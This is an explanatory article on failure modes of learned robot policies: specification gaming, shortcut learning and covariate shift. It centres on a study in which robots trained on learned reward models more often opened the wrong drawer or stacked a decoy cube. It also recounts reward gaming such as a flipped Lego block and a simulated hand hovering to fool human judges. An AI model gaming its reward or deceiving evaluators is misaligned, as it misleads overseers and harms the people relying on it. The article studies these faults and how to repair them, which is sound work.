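# Shortcut learning, covariate shift and specification gaming in robot policies: how they differ and why it matters

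## How do robots learn to act, and what does it mean to specify a task?

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) calls designing such programs by hand notoriously difficult, and engineers now commonly train them on data instead. A trained policy can do the wrong thing for different reasons. The training may have rewarded the wrong thing, so that the robot satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome (specification gaming). The policy may rely on a cue that predicted the right action in the training data but is irrelevant to the task (shortcut learning). Or the robot may encounter situations that were rare in the training data. This is a case of covariate shift, where the frequency of different inputs changes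 but the right action for each input stays the same. Whether these are separate faults or versions of one fault depends partly on evidence and partly on how people define the terms.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A hypothetical warehouse robot arm lifts parcels off a belt and drops each into a left or right bin, according to a written instruction that comes with the parcel. One parcel meant for the right bin ends up in the left.

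The arm's policy receives images, joint angles and the instruction, and returns motor commands many times a second. Mathematically, it is a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of choosing action a in situation s. Its output depends on many numbers inside a neural network, together called θ, which training adjusts.

One way to adjust them starts from demonstrations. A person steers the arm by remote control while a computer records, at every instant, what the sensors registered and which command the person gave. Behaviour cloning treats that recording as a set of worked examples. Given M recorded pairs (s_j, a_j), the procedure searches for the θ with the smallest average error:

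θ* = arg min over θ of (1/M) Σ_j ℓ(a_j, f(s_j, θ))

Here f(s, θ) is the policy's output and ℓ is a penalty for departing from the demonstrator. For continuous commands such as joint speeds, a common penalty is the squared distance between the policy's command and the demonstrator's. When the policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, the penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's choice. The formula has no term for the parcel or the bin, so an error of a given size receives the same penalty while the gripper crosses empty air as it does at the moment of release, though only the error at release is likely to send a parcel to the wrong city.

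Reinforcement learning doesn't need a demonstrator to show the correct action. The policy acts, a reward function returns a number after each step, and training raises the expected total. For the warehouse arm, the reward might be 1 when a parcel lands in the correct bin and 0 otherwise. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward general enough for almost any task. The robot loses one point per step, plus a large constant C if the attempt is labelled a "failure" at the end. An attempt that succeeds at step T therefore totals −T, and one that fails at step T totals −T − C. The policy raises its expected total by succeeding more often and more quickly, with success defined by the label.

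Much recent work trains vision-language-action (VLA) models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device lists text, images and the robot's joint readings as inputs, and numerical actions as the output. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of pictures and text, and continue training it on robot recordings. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters. It predicts an "action chunk", a short run of future commands, and VLAs of this kind often execute only the beginning of the chunk before predicting again. The model is trained by behaviour cloning with an instruction as an added input, which means raising the log-probability of the recorded chunk, given recent observations and the prompt.

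### Imitation first, reinforcement often afterwards

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe modern large-scale robot control as based mainly on behaviour cloning and imitation learning. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) says that VLAs, too, rely on supervised imitation for most of their pretraining and most of their later adaptation.

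Developers add reinforcement learning because copying demonstrations eventually stops improving performance. According to Physical Intelligence's post announcing its *π*0.6* model (Amin and colleagues, 2025), demonstrations alone can get a robot to succeed about half the time without much difficulty, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

In outline, the company's method, Recap, starts with engineers pretraining a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then fine-tuning it on demonstrations of a single task, such as making espresso. The robot next attempts the task on its own, with an operator sometimes taking over to correct a mistake, and each attempt is labeled a success or failure. A second network, the value function, learns from those labels to predict how many steps remain until success. Actions that improve the predicted outcome by enough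 are tagged "Advantage: positive", the others are tagged "Advantage: negative", and the policy trains again on all the tagged recordings. When the robot is in use, engineers give the policy the positive tag. By Amin and colleagues' own measurements, Recap more than doubled the rate of completed tasks on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved the failure rate.

Other groups work in the same order. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to GR00T, a VLA with a different design, for humanoid robots in shops. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune pretrained VLAs on tasks such as plugging in a string of lights. It reports 30 successes in 30 trials on every task, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. That is impressive, though a robot that fails one time in ten would still succeed 30 times in a row about 4% of the time.

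"Imitation, then reinforcement" is a simplification. Recap already uses rewards in pretraining, and its reward never acts on the policy directly, because the policy is still trained to predict recorded actions, with the tag as an extra input. Ai and colleagues mixed the two methods further in π0.7. They trained it on demonstrations, failed attempts and recorded runs of policies that had gone through reinforcement learning, and annotated the data for speed, quality and mistakes. So a reward chosen for one robot can shape the examples that another robot learns to copy.

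A person or a program also has to produce the reward. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score images of a robot at work. One version rated progress on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 1. The training labels were based on elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a successful video counted as half done. On held-out frames, the model gave the exact score 13.87% of the time and came within 0.2 of it about half the time. Even so, rewards of this kind improved on the imitation-trained starting policy in simulation. A rough score can evidently be useful, but a policy that trains on it optimizes one model's estimate of progress.

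### What people want, what training measures, what the robot does

In everyday use, a robot's "task" can mean any of three things, which Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* with the example of a robot that should carry a mug across a room. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. Plainer names for these are the intended task, the training objective and the learned behaviour.

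The warehouse arm's intended task is to put each parcel in the bin given in its instruction, undamaged and at a useful pace. The task surely also includes not hitting anyone, though people may not think to write that down. The training objective is a number, either an average penalty or a total reward. The learned behaviour is what the trained network does across all the situations the arm might encounter, and one misplaced parcel is a very small sample of that.

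A robot can meet a task's success criterion without doing everything its designers want. In the ordinary T-shirt task of Amin and colleagues, the robot succeeded if it folded one item and stacked it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. In a separate experiment, they required a correct fold with the collar facing up, to test whether reinforcement learning could remove the robot's habit of leaving it face down. If the criterion doesn't specify the collar's position, collar-up and collar-down folds receive the same label.

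Behaviour cloning has a gap of its own. Its objective is resemblance to a demonstrator, and resemblance is a stand-in for getting parcels into the right bins. Rudner and Toner write that learning from demonstrations circumvents specification problems, which seems too generous, even by their own lights. One of their examples of misspecification is a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that learned from the people the company had already hired and marked down applications containing words like "women's". Scoring applicants by their likeness to past hires is not far from scoring commands by their likeness to past commands. (Rudner and Toner use "specification" narrowly, for the objective; a broader usage includes the training data and environment as well.)

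### The situations in the data and the situations on the job

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each one occurs. After deployment, the distribution may be different. Sometimes this is because the world has changed, for example because the warehouse has bought shinier packaging or a cleaner has knocked a camera. But the distribution can also change without any outside cause, because a robot's own actions determine much of what its sensors register next.

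Here d_E denotes the situations a demonstrator reaches, and d_π denotes those the policy reaches when it controls the arm. Behaviour cloning lowers the average of ℓ over d_E, but where the parcel ends up depends on what the policy does over d_π. The two would coincide if the policy copied the demonstrator perfectly, but Santana lists several reasons why it won't: a network that is too small, a finite set of demonstrations, noisy sensors, delayed commands, and operators who hesitate or overshoot. Each small departure can carry the robot somewhere the demonstrator rarely went, where the policy has little training data to go on and the next error is more likely. Theorists have bounded how fast such errors can add up.

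A robot's visible failure may come long after the mistake that caused it. Physical Intelligence describes an imitation-trained robot that struggled to insert a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. The problem may not have been the insertion, because the robot had earlier picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that camera feedback helps a robot respond to such deviations, but this feedback does not guarantee that the demonstrations cover every situation the robot encounters.

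Engineers commonly check a cloned policy by holding some demonstrations out of training and measuring its prediction error on them. This held-out error is still an average over d_E, because a person, not the policy, produced every situation in the test.

Held-out error can be a poor guide to task success. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites a finding from robomimic, an earlier study of learning from demonstrations, that the saved version of a policy with the lowest held-out error could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best saved version. It also describes a community experiment in which one policy's held-out error rose while its success in simulation improved.

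Park and Levine reproduced this pattern under tighter control. They wrote scripted demonstrators that imitate the smooth, narrow, occasionally mistaken movements of people, and trained policies on 30,000 simulated demonstrations of one task and 10,000 of another. Held-out error kept growing, yet success generally did not fall. Stopping training at the lowest held-out error would have produced a substantially worse policy on both tasks. The results are from simulation, with two random seeds per curve, and Park and Levine do not claim to fully explain them.

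The researchers test some possible explanations. The squared distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones tracked success better than the training loss did, but it levelled off while success was still rising. A policy that nearly memorises its demonstrations may also stay close to the demonstrator's paths and so avoid unfamiliar situations, but the researchers leave this for future measurement. Work cited in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* found that action error predicts success better when researchers compute it only over the critical segments of a demonstration. That makes sense, because action error computed over the whole demonstration weighs a swing through empty air and the release of a parcel equally.

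### Four histories of one misplaced parcel

The supervisor of the hypothetical warehouse finds a parcel in the left bin, although the instruction was to put it in the right one. This could have happened in at least four ways.

In one case, engineers fine-tuned the arm by reinforcement learning. The arm received full reward whenever a sensor registered a parcel falling into either bin, and a small penalty for each second of movement. The left bin is closer to the belt, and over weeks of training the arm came to put every parcel there.

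The arm may instead have learned only from demonstrations, with no reward. Operators recorded all the left-bin examples in one week, with the camera on a post by the door. A technician then moved the camera to the opposite wall, and the operators recorded the right-bin examples in a second week. The camera's position therefore predicted the correct bin as well as the instruction did. The warehouse later mounted its camera by the door, so the arm goes to the left bin whatever the instruction. Testing on held-out demonstrations from the same two weeks didn't reveal the problem, because the camera's position matched the bin in those too.

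Perhaps the demonstrations were fine and the arm normally follows its instructions, but this time the gripper caught the parcel by one corner. The parcel hung at an angle that no operator had produced and blocked part of the wrist camera's view. The next few commands were slightly off and moved the arm to positions even further from anything in the recordings, and the gripper opened over the left bin.

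In the remaining history, the policy receives its own recent movements as input, alongside the images. The arm always swings briefly left to clear a guard rail, then turns towards the bin named in the instruction. In the recordings, an arm moving left at one instant is nearly always still moving left at the next, so a policy that repeats its last movement matches the demonstrator at every step except the turn. On this parcel, the arm cleared the rail and kept moving left instead of turning.

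## When is a robot gaming its specification?

Of the four hypothetical arms that dropped a parcel into the wrong bin, only one received its full reward, because its sensor counted a parcel in either bin. Its behaviour fits the definition of specification gaming in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind blog post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020): behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An arm that drops the parcel on the floor also misses the intended outcome, but it isn't gaming its specification because it earns no reward.

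Under this definition, an arm can game its specification without knowing that the loophole exists. Training tends to converge on the easiest way to earn reward once the policy has produced it by chance, even if the designers intended something else.

### Flipped blocks and hovering hands

Krakovna and colleagues recount two robot cases from 2017. In one, Popov and colleagues wanted an arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm wasn't touching the block. Instead of stacking the red block, the arm turned it upside down. This also raised the bottom face and was much easier than lifting, aligning and releasing the block.

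Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated hand to grasp an object using a reward model learned from people's judgements of clips, rather than a formula. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Unlike Popov's formula, which left out part of the task, the judges had the right task in mind, but they couldn't tell from the clips whether the hand had done it.

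Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly to include the training environment, so they also count a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground as specification gaming. Its designers had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics.

### A definition with two reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replace "the intended outcome" with a second reward function. The proxy reward is the one that training uses, and the true reward expresses what the designers want. J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) are the totals that policy π can expect under each. The two rewards are "hackable", relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

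J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy also gives 1 for a clean bedroom but still nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The kitchen adds at most 1 to the true reward, so it can cancel an advantage on the proxy but not reverse it.

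Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable in principle, and they acknowledge that their definition is conservative. The definition also applies to a pair of reward functions, so it can't classify a single episode as Krakovna's can.

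The Lego arm shows the difference. Suppose the true return is the rate of correct stacks, and the arm initially built none. Learning to flip blocks raised the proxy but left the true return at zero. The inequality is met only if we compare the block-flipping policy with a clumsier one that scores lower on the proxy but occasionally builds a stack.

### Pushing a can instead of lifting it

The 2025 paper *SimpleVLA-RL* reported a case that is harder to classify. The researchers fine-tuned a VLA in simulation with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. One task was to move a can next to a pot. In the demonstrations, the arm grasps the can, carries it over and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place instead. The researchers named this behaviour "pushcut" and presented it as a strategy the policy had discovered for itself.

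If the designers only wanted the can beside the pot, pushing it there is a legitimate new solution. Departing from the demonstrations isn't evidence of gaming, because a demonstration shows one way to reach a goal without showing which parts of the method matter. But the same push would be gaming if the designers also cared about something the reward left out, such as not spilling an open can or not scratching the tabletop. Similarly, the face-down collars on Physical Intelligence's folded T-shirts are a fault only if someone wanted the collars up.

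Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37 at the other, and say that there is no objective way to distinguish between them. That seems right if "objective" means judging only from the robot's behaviour and its reward. In practice, the designers can often decide by stating what they wanted, preferably before they see what the robot does. The pushed can looks like a solution to the task as stated.

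### Rewards from a model that watches video

Popov's mistake was visible in his formula, but a learned reward model has no formula to inspect, so engineers have to find its errors by testing.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 22 vision-language models scored 2,831 recordings of real robots, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), by comparing the scores with labels that people had checked. The best model, the researchers' own RoboReward 8B, had an average error of 0.665 levels. The average error was 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 1.607 for the weakest model. Accuracy also varied a lot between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro had an average error of 0.395 on one group of recordings and 1.491 on another.

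A reward with errors of this size can still train a robot. With RoboReward 8B as the reward, a real arm's success rate at pulling out a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. Its success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person supplied the reward. Each figure comes from 20 trials. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google trained for robotics, as the reward, the arm reached only 45% on the drawer task and 10% on the towel task.

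Scores can also depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept 2,390 recordings fixed and reworded their goals, using 21,673 paraphrases. In one example, a model gives the same recording a 1 under "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 under "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rewording described the finished state instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both failing and passing scores to 60.7% of the recordings, and RoboReward 8B did so for 11.4%. Jeung and colleagues attribute RoboReward 8B's lower rate to its training on robot recordings. This is plausible, but their recordings come from the RoboReward benchmark, so the comparison may favour that model.

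Errors in a reward model can lead to gaming when a policy can reproduce them. Random errors are less dangerous because they partly cancel over thousands of episodes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated nut-assembly task. An off-the-shelf vision-language model, used as a success detector, often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task once in five runs.

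*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model whose designers anticipated several of these problems. The model learned from more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. It predicts how far a task has progressed, whether the robot has succeeded, and which of two recordings fits an instruction better. Its training also deliberately pairs some recordings with instructions for a different task and sets the correct progress score to zero. A robot that competently performs the wrong task should therefore earn no reward.

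### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) tested whether that holds once a policy trains against the reward. In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An episode succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If the task fails and the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the episode counts as a "wrong-object failure". The simulator assigns these labels from the drawers' positions, which the reward models never receive.

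The researchers started with a diffusion policy, which produces a short sequence of commands by refining random noise in steps. It had learned from 167 demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Over 512 test episodes, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. In most of the remaining episodes, it made little progress with any drawer.

They then fine-tuned this policy by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 practice episodes per run. In five runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate, from eight video frames, of the probability that the robot had succeeded. Five control runs used the same starting policy and training method, but the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers later added runs that used RoboReward 8B and runs that used the reward formula Robometer's developers had published, which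 combines a penalty for each step with predicted progress.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the control's 1.6 is compatible with no change, whereas each of the learned rewards clearly increased wrong-object failures. Only the reward differed between the groups, so it must have caused the difference. For the same reason, retraining on a trusted reward can serve as a diagnostic test.

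The success figures slightly overstate Robometer's performance because an episode in which the arm opens both drawers counts as a success. After the researchers added three more runs per reward, Robometer's average gain in success was 10.0 points, and about half of that gain came from episodes in which the arm also pulled out the upper drawer. In the control, such episodes accounted for about a quarter of the gain.

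The arm opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of episodes before any reward training, so those episodes can't be reward gaming. Training on Robometer raised the rate to about 25%, and the reward explains only that increase. Wrong-drawer episodes from before and after this training may look identical on video, so an observer can't tell from a single episode whether the robot is gaming its reward.

Luo and colleagues also traced where the additional failures came from, in a second study that began with a policy that had some earlier training on both reward models. They compared the same test episodes before and after five runs of Robometer training. Of the episodes that had been ordinary failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The policy had mostly replaced ineffective attempts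 with effective ones, though some of these were on the wrong drawer.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers built a full-scale copy of the cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials and completed the task in 10.8%. The control policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% and completed the task in 20.0%. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, more often than they completed the task (17.5%). The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer rates between the Robometer and control policies has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but it excludes zero, and each of the three Robometer policies did worse than each of the three controls.

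### How an accurate reward model hid the fault

Engineers who train on a learned reward usually check that the reward model separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. Both checks passed on the drawer task.

A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks respectable. But the failures were a mixture. Of 424 failures, 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures and 352 (83%) were other failures. Robometer scored successes above the other failures with probability 0.914, and above wrong-object failures with probability 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average:

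0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The overall AUROC mostly reflects failures that are common and easy to detect. In the study of the partly trained policy, Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.813, even though it ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372).

Luo and colleagues found the reason by changing the instruction while keeping the videos the same. Under "pick up the cup", every kind of episode scored close to zero, so Robometer's scores do depend on the type of task. Under "open the top drawer", episodes in which the arm opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.747) than those in which it opened the top one (0.602). The model apparently gives high scores when a drawer opens, largely regardless of which drawer the instruction names, which looks like a shortcut within the reward model.

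That is surprising, given that Robometer trained on mismatched instructions. A likely explanation is that the mismatches were too easy. If a recording of a robot opening a drawer is usually mismatched with an instruction for an unrelated task, the model can reject the pair without learning to tell drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend harder mismatches, in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene. RoboReward's training is closer to this because it pairs successful recordings with instructions that the robot only nearly fulfilled. Yet RoboReward 8B made the same mistake when the instruction was "open the top drawer", giving 4.91 out of 5 for opening the middle drawer and 4.83 for opening the top one.

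Lee and colleagues had reported a much more reassuring result, a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the performance of policies trained on it. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured how often policies succeeded, and success did rise on the drawer task. They didn't separately count episodes in which the robot competently did something else. A better average score can make a reward model more useful without making it safe against a particular, uncommon error.

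### Why both outcomes grew

An idealised model of training explains how success and wrong-object failures can rise together. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution over episodes departs from the old one. The temperature β sets the price of departing: a high β means weak optimization. Let π_β be the policy that multiplies the old probability of each episode τ by e^(r(τ)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Substituting π_β turns the objective into a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π_β). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π_β itself:

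π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

In an invented example with shares close to those of the drawer task, every success scores 0.8, every wrong-object failure 0.7 and every other failure 0.2. The temperature is 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score r | e^(r/0.5) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.842 | 35% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.568 | 23% |
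| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.029 | 42% |

Success doubles, but wrong-object failures also grow by two thirds, even though the reward model correctly ranks successes higher. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all episodes, which is 0.37 here. The typical failure scores very little, which keeps the overall average low enough for wrong-object failures to exceed it. On the real drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

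The effect of stronger optimization depends on which outcome has the top scores. With the same invented numbers, the wrong-object share peaks at about 29% near a temperature of 0.2, then falls to 10% at 0.05 as successes replace those failures. If a wrong-object failure scores 0.9 instead of 0.7, the success rate rises from 17% to 39% at a temperature of 0.2, then drops to 14% at 0.05, where the robot opens the wrong drawer 86% of the time. People usually associate this rise and fall in true performance with reward hacking, but an engineer who stopped optimizing at the peak would see only the rise.

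Real fine-tuning doesn't follow the formula exactly. It can produce new behaviour, while the formula can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already shows. Real scores also vary among episodes with the same outcome. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's actual episodes to match the reward gain from training, and predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2, so the prediction got the direction of both changes right but underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures.

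### A prediction about stacking

Because the rule needs only the starting policy's episodes, Luo and colleagues could test it in advance on a second task. A simulated arm has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target and half the decoy, and it chose a cube mostly by position. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target, so the scores of those two outcomes are the ones to compare.

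Robometer gave higher scores to cubes that came from the second of the two positions. When the decoy was almost the same red as the target, position affected the score more than the difference between the cubes did. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks if the near-red decoy was in the second position, but not if the two cubes were swapped. In a third arrangement, the target stayed in the first position, and the decoy was near-red in some episodes and blue in others. They predicted no increase there either, because Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the target much better and the policy chooses one position for both kinds of episode.

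All three predictions held. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where success reached 88% and 84%. Control runs that rewarded true success eliminated wrong-object stacks even in the first arrangement. The same reward model therefore had opposite effects in different arrangements, which makes it hard to certify a reward model as sound without knowing the policy and the scene.

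Applying the rule requires judging which outcomes compete. Someone who applied the drawer version to the second arrangement would have compared decoy stacks, at about 0.52, with the average over all episodes, 0.34, and wrongly predicted an increase. Luo and colleagues made this judgement before training, and the rule matched the results in all nine of their main studies, including seven where they had made the prediction in advance. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the group that proposed the rule ran all of them.

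### Does the drawer result count as gaming?

By Krakovna's definition, the additional wrong-drawer openings count. They earned nearly as much reward as successes, and the middle drawer stayed shut.

Skalse's definition requires a true return, and the obvious candidate is the success rate. The Robometer-trained policies scored 0.137 higher on Robometer, on average, than the starting policy, but they also succeeded more often, so this comparison doesn't meet the inequality. However, the definition allows a comparison of any two policies, including a control policy and a Robometer-trained one. Over eight runs each, the Robometer-trained policies scored 0.056 higher on Robometer than the controls, but their success rate was 4.5 points lower, and neither interval includes zero. Moving from a control policy to a Robometer-trained one therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return,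 so the two rewards are hackable.

That is a weak criticism, since nearly every imperfect reward is hackable. A restricted version of the experiment produced a more damaging result. This version let training choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs to an otherwise frozen policy. In three of the five drawer runs with Robometer, training itself moved the policy in the direction the definition describes, with the reward rising while success reliably fell. In one of these runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 episodes, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

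The success rate may also be the wrong choice of true return. It treats opening the wrong drawer as no worse than opening none, and few owners would agree if the wrong drawer held medicines or knives. Suppose a success is worth 1, a wrong-object failure is worth −c, and any other failure is worth 0. In the main experiment, Robometer training then changed the true return per hundred episodes by 10.2 − 10.9c, which is negative once c exceeds about 0.94. Training therefore made the robot worse for an owner who minds a wrong drawer as much as they value a right one, and in that case the main experiment meets Skalse's inequality directly. By the same measurements, training made the robot better for an owner who doesn't mind wrong drawers, so the verdict depends on a preference that nobody had written down.

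### Repairing the reward

Engineers can also use Luo and colleagues' rule as a check before training. They run the starting policy once, label the outcomes, score every episode with the proposed reward, and see whether wrong-object failures outscore the episodes they compete with. This took between 120 and 512 episodes in the studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person could label the outcomes from video. The check depends on someone having already thought of the wrong-object category.

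If the reward fails the check, limiting how far training moves the policy from its starting point doesn't solve the problem. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures had already increased at the earliest checkpoint and kept increasing as the policy moved further away. Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the correct instruction doesn't help either, because Robometer distinguishes the two instructions so poorly that the difference ranks wrong-object failures above successes.

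The repair that worked changes the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated episode, the computer restores the recorded scene, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the frames again and scores them with the same Robometer. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new frames show it beside a closed middle drawer and an upper drawer that hasn't moved. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. After training on these scores, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as in the control. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong-object stacks. On the Franka arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

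Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the improvement comes from the reset. A simpler rule, which cancels the reward whenever an unnamed object moves more than 1 mm, failed badly on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training under the rule cut successes to 25 in 512 episodes.

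Other repairs use labels or demonstrations. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer episodes with outcome labels from the simulator. Using it as the reward for the partly trained policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Gumbsch and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and rewrote its instruction. A second vision-language model proposed new wordings, and they kept those that reduced errors on a few demonstrations, weighting false reports of success a hundred times as heavily as missed successes. This suits the nut-assembly problem well because every part of a demonstration before the task is finished is an example of "not done yet". It seems less suited to the drawer problem because demonstrations of the correct task never show a robot competently opening the wrong drawer.

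Re-rendering also hides changes to objects that the instruction doesn't mention. If the arm knocks over a glass while opening the middle drawer, Robometer receives a scene in which the glass is still upright. The drawer policies pulled out the upper drawer about as often as the control policies did, so they didn't exploit this gap. In a more cluttered room, the engineers would have to decide which unnamed objects matter and add them to the reward.

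## How do robot policies learn shortcuts from demonstrations?

A policy can competently carry out the wrong task even if it was never trained on a reward. For example, one of the hypothetical warehouse arms went to the left bin regardless of the instruction because the camera was by the door. Researchers have produced the same fault in simulators and on real arms, usually by deliberately adding the misleading cue.

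### Two rules that fit the same recordings

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, define a shortcut by dividing the factors behind an observation x into two groups. The task-relevant factors u determine the right action y. They include the instruction and the position of the object. The irrelevant factors v, such as the camera's viewpoint or the colour of the tablecloth, change the image but not the right action, so p(y | x) = p(y | u). A policy π has learned a shortcut if its output depends on v as well:

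π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u)

Relying on v helps in training only if the two groups are correlated in the data, which means p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) p_train(v).

In the warehouse's two weeks of recordings, the rules "use the bin in the instruction" and "use the bin that goes with this camera position" always give the same command. Behaviour cloning therefore assigns both rules the same loss, so which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn.

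Xing and colleagues suspect that policies often favor visual cues because these cues vary more. Moving a camera changes nearly every pixel, while two instructions may differ by one word. They illustrate this with a linear policy whose weights start at zero. The first training step changes each factor's weight in proportion to the factor's covariance with the action, so placing two viewpoints ten times farther apart makes the first change to the viewpoint's weight about ten times larger. Real policies aren't linear, so the example makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't prove it.

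Researchers swap the pairings to find out which rule a policy has learned. In the warehouse, they would give a left-bin instruction while the camera is on the opposite wall. Both the instruction and the viewpoint are familiar, but the combination is out of distribution. A policy can fail this test by doing the task that the demonstrations paired with the viewpoint, or by attempting the right task but not completing it. Only the first failure suggests a shortcut, so careful studies count the two separately.

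### Why pooled datasets contain misleading cues

Many generalist policies learn from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate projects. Each project tends to film its own tasks, in its own rooms, from a few camera positions. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of OXE's sub-datasets and found that most contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. Image features from different sub-datasets also form separate clusters, whereas those from widely used image datasets overlap. The look of a room can therefore reveal which project an episode comes from, which narrows down the task.

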